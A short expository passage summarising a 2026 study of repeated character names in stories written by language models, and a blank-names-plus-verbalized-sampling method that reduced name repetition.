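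Verbalized sampling also keeps no record of earlier requests, so thousands of separate stories can still share the same few names. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, generated 44,782 stories with 20 models. With ordinary prompts, two characters picked at random from a model's stories had the same name 7.3% of the time. When the most common names were banned, the models repeated other names instead, and the share of names that real people have fell by more than half. It worked better to have the model write each story with blanks for the names and then propose several sets of names by verbalized sampling. A program picked among the sets, favouring names that had seldom appeared before, and the rate of shared names fell to 0.4%.
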